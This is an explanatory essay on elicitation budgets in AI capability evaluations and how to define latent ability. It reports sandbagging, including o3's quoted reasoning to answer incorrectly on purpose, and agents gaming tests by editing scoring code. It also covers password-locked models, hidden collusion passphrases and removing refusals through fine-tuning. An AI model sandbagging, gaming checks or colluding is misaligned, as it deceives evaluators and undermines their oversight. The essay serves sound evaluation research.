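# Fine-Tuning Budgets in AI Capability Evaluations and the Definition of Latent Ability

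## Why a model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do, such as write working software, answer graduate-level chemistry questions or break into a computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and academic groups run their own. Evaluators usually reword the prompt, add tools and allow many attempts at each task, and they sometimes train the model further on examples of it. This is called elicitation, and it is meant to bring out abilities the model already has. Every evaluation has an elicitation budget, which is a limit on the data, compute, money, staff time or attempts that evaluators can use. If the model still fails when they reach that limit, they may report that it cannot do the task, which is called an inability claim.

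### Where a model's abilities come from, and what each stage costs

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on worked examples of the behaviour its developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The remaining methods do not change the weights. Prompting changes only the text the model receives. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries or a plan. The inference budget is the number of tokens, steps, hours or attempts the model may use on a task.

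Few developers publish what each training stage costs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a mid-sized open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The main pretraining run took 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs), then 35 days on 1,024, which comes to just under $2 million at the paper's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Supervised fine-tuning took four parallel runs, each using 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about $74,000 in total. Extending the reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs cost roughly $226,000. The proportions vary considerably between developers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, out of 2.788 million for the full training. The largest companies spend far more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*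 (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, out of about $5 billion on research compute.

Prompting takes a few hours of staff time, and a good scaffold takes perhaps some weeks of engineering. Inference is usually cheap, but long tasks can make it expensive. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, spent about $1,000 having an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) build a simple iPhone app and publish it. Only $25 went on development, and nearly all the rest was spent on having the agent repeatedly check whether Apple had approved the app. They put the cost of an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler at about $20,000. Prompting is usually the cheapest method, followed by scaffolding, fine-tuning and pretraining, but a single long agent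 run can cost more than a small fine-tuning job.

### Who acts on an inability claim

Developers use claims that a model cannot do something dangerous in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train further or to release. A model's intentions matter less if it cannot do the dangerous thing, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that this argument from inability typically rests on capability evaluations. Governments rely on the same tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, runs elicitation experiments partly to inform ministers and officials about AI risks, according to its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that rules such as the EU AI Act increasingly require testing for dangerous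 capabilities before deployment. They reanalysed published results and found that several widely cited negative findings rest on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

Claims that AI cannot do something also appear well outside safety work. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one then available, and they estimate that about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may therefore be reading about an old, small model that was given no tools and only one attempt.

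### What a success establishes and what a failure leaves open

When a model completes a task, it shows that at least one way of prompting, equipping or training the model lets it do that task. A claim that the model can't do the task is much broader, because it covers every method within some range, and evaluators have tried only a few of them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can give lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its best. This view was common by 2026, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) presents it as such, adding that a claim of inability is "only as good as the effort spent asking".

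Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance at exploiting buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, the model exploited 5% of the flaws. Project Naptime then ran the model with the same weights but a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when given several.

Successes can mislead too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which agents found the answers in online blogs, copied a fix from the project's own later history, or edited the scoring code. A single success also doesn't show that the model would succeed on a typical attempt. But a careful reader can usually catch a false success in the transcript. The transcript of a failure shows at best why that attempt failed,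 so the reader still doesn't know whether a different attempt would have succeeded.

A failure is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, but its strength depends on the probability, q, that the evaluators' methods would have brought the ability out if the model had it. A model without the ability always fails, while a model with it fails with probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule, a failure therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1 − q. If the odds start out even, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 9% when q is 0.9, but only to about 47% when q is 0.1.

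Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, develops a more general version for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Kaur argues that a clean run, meaning one with no harmful output, can be useful evidence. Suppose a benchmark of 520 prompts is used to judge whether a model produces harmful output at a given rate or at half that rate. A clean run favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the given rate is one in a hundred, but by a factor of only 1.03 if it is one in ten thousand. Kaur also finds that a clean run on such a benchmark gives almost no support to the claim that no elicitation at all would produce the output, however many prompts it contains, because a capable model that rarely shows the behaviour would very likely have passed as well.

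Better methods help far more than extra prompts. Kaur describes a procedure that draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. One failed run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful output from a fixed benchmark with a harm rate of one in a thousand. But people who claim a model lacks an ability rarely know q, which depends on what might have kept the model from doing the task.

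### Why capable models fail

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. Philosophers and evaluators disagree about what it means to have an ability, but the usual reasons a model fails to show one it has are fairly mundane, and they call for different responses. Evaluators usually find these reasons by reading transcripts. AISI, for instance, advises trying further elicitation when a model refuses many tasks and repairing the test environment when it has trouble accessing tools.

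Refusal is the easiest cause of failure to spot. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a test of hacking skill looks like one. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts all of these as failures to do the task. Rewording the request sometimes avoids a refusal, but a small amount of fine-tuning is more reliable. So is using a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. Several agents in the same study gave up instead. In around 30% of their messages on difficult tasks, they declared the problem unsolvable with the information provided. A scaffold that reports the remaining budget and prompts the agent to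 try again may be enough to overcome this.

Sometimes a model does the task but submits its work in the wrong format. AISI had instructed its agents to call a tool on every turn, and two of them did so on fewer than half of their turns. A worked example in the prompt or a little supervised fine-tuning generally fixes bad formatting. The grader may also be at fault, which no change to the model can fix. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

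Poor tools probably account for more failures than either. In the studies that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool errors sometimes caused half or more of the task failures, and supplying a missing tool often raised scores by over 10%. Fixing these problems requires engineering work on the scaffold and the environment. Prompts need similar care. In one case, an instruction to abstain when unsure conflicted with the scaffold's own prompt and lowered accuracy. Fixing tools and prompts takes staff time but very little compute, and the gains can be large. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

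A model may also fail because it runs out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A larger inference budget does not always help, though. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token limits on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Scores in hacking and mathematics kept climbing well past the usual budgets, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off early. More tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work.

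The last reason is sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues quote the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which said that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Scores alone may not reveal this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* recounts that researchers have fine-tuned models to imitate the whole profile of a weaker model. Better tools and more tokens do little to overcome sandbagging. Fine-tuning on correct answers may work, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no such answers for abilities beyond human skill.

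### Where to stop

Each of these remedies takes effort, and evaluators can nearly always do a little more. If testing of GPT-4 Turbo had ended with CyberSecEval 2, a reader would have concluded that the model mostly lacked the ability to exploit buffer overflows. The ability was latent, which means that a model does not show it by default but does after some elicitation. This definition depends on how much elicitation is allowed. With a budget of zero, every refusal and formatting error counts as inability. But evaluators with an unlimited budget could train the model on almost any learnable task until it succeeded, and abilities that the training itself had taught would then count as latent. The boundary between latent and absent abilities has to lie somewhere between these extremes, and in practice evaluators set it by when they stop.

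Evaluators may cap a test for reasons that have little to do with the model. In one series of hacking tests, AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple scaffold. It said that this setup understates what models can do, but the results could be compared across models. AISI summarises such results as a time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimate is about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million. An official who saw only the first figure would class a ten-hour intrusion as beyond these models, although the second figure puts it within their reach.

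Both figures are correct, and which one the official needs depends on what the claim is for. Barnett and Thiergart argue that when the concern is human misuse, evaluators have to consider only what people could get the model to do, and that an amateur can get it to do much less than a state can. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had found. Whoever sets the budget takes a position on these questions, often without recording it. Of the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem before answering, was on.

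Researchers need to set a similar limit when they define what a model knows. Latent knowledge is information that a model has and may use internally but does not report. A researcher might fail to get a fact by asking, then recover it from the model's internal activity with a small trained classifier. Whether the fact counts as the model's knowledge or as something the classifier learned depends on how much effort the definition allows the researcher to spend recovering it.

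## Deciding what "unable" means before testing

Two evaluators can agree on every score a model has received and still disagree about whether it can do the task. Commenters on a 2023 essay about AI testing discussed a hypothetical example. A company spends $100 million pretraining a model. Evaluators spend $1,000 fine-tuning it, find that it succeeds at a task only 50% of the time, and declare it incapable. Someone later spends $1 million fine-tuning the same model on a correspondingly larger dataset, and it succeeds 95% of the time. Perhaps the model had the ability all along and the first team spent too little to bring it out. Or perhaps the second run taught the model an ability it had lacked, and the first verdict was right. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so which one is right depends on what the first team meant by "incapable".

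Evaluators need to define "unable" before they test. Once the scores are in, each side can pick the definition that suits it, since a company that wants to release its model has a reason to stop spending at $1,000 and its critics have a reason to continue. Evaluators also need to know what evidence to collect, because some definitions require expert demonstrations of the task and others require a record of every separate attempt, which they may be unable to reconstruct afterwards.

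### Ability as what light training brings out

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave an early definition of "capable" in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs, and they wanted to know whether it ever wrote worse code than it could. They call a model misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it is capable of the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. They therefore had to define "capable" for a model that isn't showing the ability.

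They count a model as capable of a task if prompt engineering gets it to do the task, or if fine-tuning does so with much less data than pretraining used. "Model surgery", presumably meaning direct changes to the model's internals, also counts, as does any other technique that draws on latent abilities without adding new ones. A model is also capable of a task if it can do a larger task that requires it. For instance, a model that regularly wins at chess must be able to tell legal moves from illegal ones.

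Chen and colleagues applied this to Codex on 158 short programming problems. For 30 of them, they wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, and put three of these in the prompt before asking for a new program. Codex then wrote worse code than it did after three correct solutions, and the gap was wider in larger models. They took the better code as evidence that Codex was capable of writing it. They also had to show that the model could tell when a user wanted correct code, but they only assumed that someone could easily fine-tune it to notice a written instruction asking for correct code. They recognized that Codex might really be unable to write good code after a buggy prompt if such prompts were unfamiliar to it, but thought this unlikely to matter much because the public code it had trained on contains plenty of similar mistakes.

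Meeting any one of these conditions is sufficient for a model to count as capable, but not necessary, which is the main problem for anyone claiming that a model is unable to do a task. A model that has failed every prompt and every small fine-tuning run may still be capable, so evaluators can never conclude "unable" from the definition alone. They have to add their own rule for when to stop trying.

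They also have to put a number on "much less data". Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on a billion tokens of virology papers and its score on a virology exam jumps. The model may well have learned some of its virology from those papers, even though a billion tokens is a thousandth or less of a modern pretraining run and so seems to count as "much less". The score might rise even if the papers were already in the pretraining data, since the model would have seen them more recently.

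Codex is at the other extreme. OpenAI trained it on 100 billion tokens, starting from GPT models that solved almost none of the benchmark's problems, and the largest Codex solved 28.8% of them on a single attempt. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a pretrained language model gave no better results than training from scratch, although training converged faster. They suggest that the code dataset may have been too large for pretraining to matter. It would be odd to conclude that the original GPT models had a latent ability to write these programs. The definition sets no boundary between a run like this and a few hundred examples, and evaluators could also measure fine-tuning by bits of information or the number of parameters changed instead of the amount of data. The condition about adding no new abilities doesn't help, because it assumes that evaluators can already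 tell revealing an ability from teaching one.

### How often a model has to succeed

The 50% score in the $100 million case is also ambiguous, because a pass rate mixes two measures that *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports separately: a ceiling, the percentage of tasks a model solves at least once, and a floor, the percentage it solves on every attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a model attempts ten tasks four times each. If it solves nine of them on every attempt, the ceiling and floor are both 90%. If it solves each of those nine only on some attempts, the ceiling is still 90% but the floor drops to 0%.

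A model that scores 50% might always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, which puts both its floor and its ceiling at 50. Or it might have an even chance on every problem. With four independent attempts at each, its expected ceiling would be about 94 and its floor about 6. If the task has a checkable result, such as a working software exploit, this second model is already close to doing the whole task, because ten attempts would give it a 99.9% chance of solving any given problem at least once, and someone could discard the failures. Calling it incapable after the $1,000 run would be a mistake under almost any definition. If the model instead always fails the same half of the problems, extra attempts won't help, and the million-dollar run extended the range of problems it can solve.

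Some researchers include a success rate in their definition of ability. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a question is within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt, p, exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats success on a task as effectively impossible if the model produces no correct answer in 128 samples, a result that puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate at about 3/128, or 0.023. The paper calls a task feasible only when the success rate is above zero by a sufficient margin, and it leaves an unstable region between the two.

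The choice of threshold affects real cases. Chen and colleagues print one programming problem that the largest Codex solved with a probability of 0.005 per sample. The problem is within the model's capability at a threshold of 0.001 but not at 0.01. A run of 128 samples would contain no success about 53% of the time, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* would more likely than not class the problem as effectively impossible. An evaluator who writes "unable" without a number could be using any of these three standards.

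### Carlsmith's hypothesis

Thresholds of this kind describe a model before any further training. Chen and colleagues also treated success after light fine-tuning as proof of ability. Joe Carlsmith (2023) proposed the converse in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*. His hypothesis is that if a model has an ability, evaluators can nearly always bring it out through training, provided that the model isn't wildly superhuman and that they can check whether it has done the task. If that is right, a failed attempt at training is good evidence that the ability is absent.

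Carlsmith borrows an example from Carl Shulman. A picture of a blue banana will appear on a computer's screen only if someone hacks the computer. The evaluators don't know how to hack it, but they can see the screen. Suppose the model could hack it but would hate to do so. Under the hypothesis, training could probably still make the banana appear, because the model already has the knowledge and training can strengthen whatever produces a success each time one occurs.

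But reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If the model never makes a real attempt, there are none, and evaluators who can't hack the computer themselves have no demonstrations to train it on. One commenter on the essay gave an extreme example, in which copies of a model share a secret passphrase that tells them to rebel. Evaluators could check whether a given phrase makes another copy misbehave, but the model could still hide the passphrase by giving it a negligible probability of appearing. Carlsmith thinks a model might hesitate to sandbag if it suspects that the evaluators, with help from other AI systems, already know how to do the task. If they do, they can train it on the correct answers and perhaps alter its motives. In that case, the model's uncertainty about what the evaluators know would prevent the sandbagging, and the power of training would matter less.

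Carlsmith also states a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks that the evaluators can do themselves. Evaluators can write demonstrations of these tasks, which makes elicitation far more likely to succeed. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) supports this distinction. Its experiments used models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations often recovered the ability without the password. Reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to judge the answers, often worked too but was less reliable.

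### The charge of circularity

Carlsmith deliberately did not define "capable" precisely, and a commenter objected that this left the hypothesis either false, tautological or too vague to assess. According to the commenter, earlier papers had used "capable" to mean that quick fine-tuning gets the model to do the task. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if fine-tuning can get a model to do a task, then training can. This would be true however models behaved, so no experiment could test it.

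The critic then listed seven cases in which a first evaluator reports failure and a later one succeeds with the same model. In three, the later evaluator has better prompts: someone else spends the same amount of time and happens to think of a better one, an expert in the field reads the transcripts and writes guidelines for whatever the model is struggling with, or another AI system writes the guidelines. In the fourth, both evaluators try many techniques, including fine-tuning, and only the second succeeds. The fifth is the $100 million model, and the sixth is a variant of it in which the second run also costs only $1,000 but a better-curated dataset raises the score from 50% to 95%. In the last, evaluators find that GPT-4 can't do a task, and in 2033 somebody gets it to succeed with the same data, similar compute and techniques improved over ten more years.

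All seven are ordinary events in testing, and none requires a scheming model. If the model was capable throughout, the first evaluator's failure was poor evidence of inability, even though the hypothesis was supposed to make such failures good evidence. If the model became capable only when someone found a better prompt, whether it counts as capable depends as much on the evaluators as on the model.

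The critic suggested replacing the word "unable" with a comparison. The hypothesis would then be that an AI system with full autonomy could do the task no better than people can get it to with current techniques and similar fine-tuning resources. The critic noted that once AI systems become better than unaided people at bringing out abilities, current techniques would have to include help from AI systems. This version fits the worry about a model that acts on its own, since it concerns what the model could achieve without human direction. It is hard to test, though, because few evaluators would give a possibly dangerous model full autonomy.

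### Separate budgets for having an ability and getting at it

Another commenter rescued the hypothesis by giving its two halves different budgets. A model is *capable* of a task if it would start doing the task after fine-tuning on at most about 1,000 demonstrations. People who know how to do the task should write the demonstrations, without tailoring them to the model. Evaluators *can get the model to do* the task if they would succeed with a large research and compute budget, which the commenter proposed setting at 1% of the pretraining budget.

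This removes the circularity because the small dataset can be hypothetical. It can be true that 1,000 demonstrations of hacking the blue-banana computer would work even if nobody has them. The hypothesis then becomes the substantive claim that if a few good examples would be enough, a large effort without them will usually succeed too. The commenter added a separate rule for models that might resist by gradient hacking, or deliberately steering the effects of their own training. Under that rule, such a model is capable of a task if it would do the task whenever doing so helped it achieve its goals.

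In the $100 million case, evaluators may spend 1% of the pretraining budget, or $1 million. The second run falls just within that limit, and the first used a thousandth of it. The critic accepted the new definitions and agreed that this case would no longer count against the hypothesis. The accidental better prompt and the guidelines, whether a human expert or an AI system wrote them, would no longer count against it either. Whether the case in which both evaluators tried many techniques still counted against it depended on the details.

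The critic and the second commenter disagreed at first about two cases. The critic thought that success with GPT-4 in 2033 would refute the hypothesis, and leaned towards thinking the same of success with the better-curated dataset. The second commenter replied that it depends on how hard the first team had tried. If both attempts on GPT-4 were cheap, the later success would be weak evidence about high-stakes testing, where evaluators would spend far more. If both used 1% of the pretraining budget, the later run might well have given GPT-4 new abilities. The curated dataset would be a counterexample only if the first attempt had been serious, with a competent team, many rounds of improvement and a budget nearer $1 million, and the second still used only $1,000 of compute. The critic broadly agreed, but admitted to having only skimmed the earlier discussion after some months away from it.

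This is probably the most useful definition to come out of the exchange, because it separates two claims that evaluators often treat as one. But for a task that no human can demonstrate, evaluators can't run the 1,000-example test, so they can't directly observe whether the model is capable in this sense. They can only report what they obtained with the larger budget. That budget is large enough to teach the model an ability, as conceded in the reply about GPT-4, so success with it doesn't show that the ability was latent.

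Evaluators also can't afford the larger budget very often. As its proposer pointed out, they may want to fine-tune a model separately for each of a thousand abilities or more. For the $100 million model, a thousand runs at $1 million each would cost $1 billion, ten times the price of pretraining. With smaller budgets, some attempts will fail for trivial reasons. The commenter hoped that evaluators might pay full cost to train a model out of sandbagging on ten or so abilities, and find that it then tried its best on the others. This would help only with sandbagging, and a model that tries its best can still fail because of a poor dataset.

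### Success when the model tries

A third reading, from the same comments, is that a model is capable of a task if it would do the task when actively trying to. On this reading, a model that finds a security flaw, withholds it during testing and exploits it later was capable all along. This fits how people talk about human ability, and philosophers have debated versions of it for over a century. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt it to language models, for which "trying" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the model having a mind.

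Harding and Sharadin begin with an account that they think most machine learning practitioners hold, if only implicitly. A model is able to do a task if there exists some set of background conditions in which it does the task reliably. Background conditions are everything about the test apart from the model, including the prompt, the sampling method and the scaffolding. This existential account explains why failure with a bad prompt doesn't prove inability. The requirement of reliability excludes flukes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It would be absurd to credit the program with the ability to answer a question just because the correct answer has some chance of appearing.

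Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. Suppose Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries and is always right. He may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by how worn they look, which happens to work for this collection. Similarly, if a prompt instructs a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the correct answer without doing the addition. Harding and Sharadin also cite research on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Its results were largely explained by three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

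They therefore add the condition that the model is trying. A model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. It counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output was aimed at the task. They propose a behavioural test for this: the output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 will give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the question asks for "the sum of" the two numbers. A model that is merely obeying the instruction to say 57 fails the test because it still says 57 when 23 becomes 24.

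In this protocol, the evaluators decide what counts as doing the task and write many test questions. They run all the questions under several sets of background conditions, then apply a preregistered test for trying and discard every output on which the model wasn't trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability; otherwise, it doesn't.

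Discarding outputs in which the model doesn't try the task can change a verdict considerably. If a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking exercises and solves 45 of the other 60, its pass rate is 45% overall but 75% on the exercises it tries. Counting only the attempts seems the right way to handle refusals, and it also explains why safety training often hides an ability without removing it. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to produce, say, hate speech, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. Worked examples in a prompt can likewise get a model to try the right task, whereas instructions to reason step by step raise its chance of success once it is trying.

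Sandbagging is harder for the behavioural test to catch. A model that secretly adds one to every sum would answer 58 when asked for 23 plus 34. Its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when the wording changes, so it passes both parts of the test and counts as trying to add. Because it is always wrong, the protocol would then class it as unable to add. Harding and Sharadin don't discuss this case, but they accept that behaviour can never fully determine what an output was aimed at, and that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings. They also note that the test breaks down for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters.

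A model that almost never tries raises a different problem. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible fix from the philosophical literature, which is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability that the model produces text that carries out the action. Evaluators would then have to decide how probable an action must be to count as available, much as they do when they set a threshold for sampling.

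The protocol doesn't remove the need for a budget either, because a negative verdict is a claim about every set of background conditions, and the evaluators will have tried only a few.

### Whether a fine-tuned model is the same model

All of this assumes that the model stays fixed while the conditions vary. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so changing the prompt or the sampling method leaves it the same model. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so Harding and Sharadin accept that the tuned model is a different model from the original, and they think this is the only principled position. They argue that tuning an old model differs only in degree from training a new one from the old one's weights. Very complex scaffolding can have the same effect as fine-tuning, because at some point it makes sense to treat the scaffolding as part of a new system.

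Taken strictly, this means no fine-tuning result directly shows whether the original model had an ability. The 95% score in the $100 million case belongs to a different model from the one the company pretrained. Chen and colleagues would use a small enough fine-tuning run to decide whether the original model had the ability, while Harding and Sharadin treat such a run as indirect evidence. If a model succeeds after fine-tuning with very little compute relative to its original training, that suggests the original already had the ability. They add that the compute needed might be a natural measure of how hard an ability is to bring out, but leave this for future work.

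The two positions are close in practice, because both depend on the fine-tuning being small without defining "small". But treating the result as evidence lets a team report that success after $1,000 of fine-tuning is strong evidence of a latent ability, and that success after $1 million is weaker evidence, without claiming that the ability appears at some exact sum.

Harding and Sharadin also separate a model's general abilities from what it can do in a particular deployment. Suppose a company runs a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability in that deployment. A regulator assessing a hosted service may need to know only what the model can do in that deployment, while anyone worried about theft or publication of the weights needs to know its general abilities, because whoever obtains the weights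 can run the model without the filter. A model's own abilities also differ from what people can do with its help. A model that can't write working malware by itself might still help an inexperienced programmer write some.

This suggests choosing the definition according to the risk being evaluated. In the misuse cases that Barnett and Thiergart describe, the harm is the same whether training reveals the ability or teaches it. For a model acting on its own, a success that took $1 million of teaching may be irrelevant. The table applies each definition to the $100 million model.

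| Definition | After the $1,000 run (50% success) | After the $1 million run (95% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Light training brings the ability out (Chen and colleagues) | No verdict, unless 50% already counts as doing the task | Able, if the larger dataset is still much smaller than the pretraining data |
| Quick fine-tuning works, with "quick" capped at $1,000 | Unable, if the task demands more than 50% | Still unable, because the run exceeds the cap |
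| Success rate per attempt above a small threshold (*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*) | The tuned model is able on about half of the problems or more | The tuned model is able on nearly all of the problems |
| "Capable" in the two-budget reply: at most about 1,000 demonstrations would be enough | Open, unless the run used such a dataset | Open, if the run used far more than 1,000 demonstrations |
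| "Can get it to" in the two-budget reply: 1% of the pretraining budget would be enough | No verdict yet, because the evaluators have spent only a thousandth of the budget | Yes, just within the budget |
| Reliable success in some background conditions (the existential account) | The tuned model is not yet reliable, though another prompt might help; no verdict on the original | The tuned model is able; no verdict on the original |
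| Reliable success when the model tries (Harding and Sharadin) | Depends on how many of the failures were real attempts | The tuned model is able, if its successes aren't coincidental; indirect evidence about the original, if $1 million counts as very little compute |

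## Setting the fine-tuning budget

Whether $1,000 of fine-tuning is enough for the $100 million model depends on who might later try to get more capability out of it. A customer who rents access to the model can do far less with it than a government that has stolen its weights. Evaluators therefore start by choosing a reference actor, the person, group or model whose potential effort the elicitation budget should match. They can then estimate how much data, compute and skill that actor could use, and try to use at least as much themselves.

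### What people could do and what the model might do

Josh Clymer separates two purposes of elicitation in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could achieve by prompting, equipping or fine-tuning a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something in deployment triggers behaviour it didn't show in testing. In both cases, evaluators replace the person or model they are worried about with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, and measure what the stand-in achieves. The limit holds only for actors no more capable than the stand-in, so it doesn't rule out every possible method.

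When the concern is misuse by people, a red team stands in for them, and the two are compared on labour and skill. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model and are probably each more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to do something dangerous, a lone terrorist is unlikely to manage it. But scaffolds and training methods keep improving, so the developer has to repeat the test periodically and be able to respond if the result changes, which is possible only while the model stays on the developer's own servers.

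When the concern is the model itself, evaluators have no rival team's budget to exceed. They build the stand-in from the model itself, either by prompting a helpful-only version or by fine-tuning on the dangerous task, and try to remove every reason it might have to hold back. Clymer thought that models of the time were probably unable to sandbag selectively. If a developer can show this, prompting a helpful-only model is enough and the fine-tuning budget can be zero. That inability is harder to assume now that o3's written reasoning has recommended deliberately wrong answers.

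If sandbagging is possible, the variety of the training tasks may matter more than the amount of compute. Suppose, as Clymer does, that a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. The model does badly on one of the test tasks, which is to collude with another model. It may be unable to collude, or it may be sandbagging on that task alone, in which case the training gave it no incentive to stop. Ten times as much compute on the same five tasks might not change the result, but adding some collusion tasks to the training set could show which explanation is right.

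Adding them creates a risk of the opposite error, because the training may teach the model to collude. Clymer notes that developers sometimes make the training and test tasks different to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever the year 2024 appears in a prompt. Success after that training would be little evidence of what GPT-2 would have done without it. The distinction between taught and latent skills hardly matters for human misuse, because both do as much harm. A budget meant to match the fine-tuning people could do therefore only needs to be large enough, but one meant to bound the model's own behaviour can also be too large.

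### Four reference actors

API customers don't hold a model's weights, so they can fine-tune it only if the developer sells fine-tuning. Even if it doesn't, evaluators may want to train away refusals, as a substitute that takes less work than finding the jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) that customers will eventually find. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a helpful-only version of o3 this way in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, treating its scores as an upper estimate of what someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. If the developer does sell fine-tuning, the budget should cover whatever the service allows. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report that training through such a service can override a hosted model's safeguards, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management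 Framework*, written jointly by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI.

Someone who steals a model's weights can train them in any way that money and skill allow. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND sorted possible thieves into five tiers. The second tier is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks and up to $10,000, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). The top tier is the equivalent of about 1,000 leading experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. These sums are for the theft, but a group that can spend $1 billion to obtain a model can presumably afford a few million to fine-tune it.

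Thieves of this kind would not gain the most from a model's help. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Zhang quotes, says that for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the groups that would benefit most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be a serious threat to well-guarded weights. A developer worried about theft should therefore fine-tune as a rich expert team would, and then ask how much the model adds to what that team could already do.

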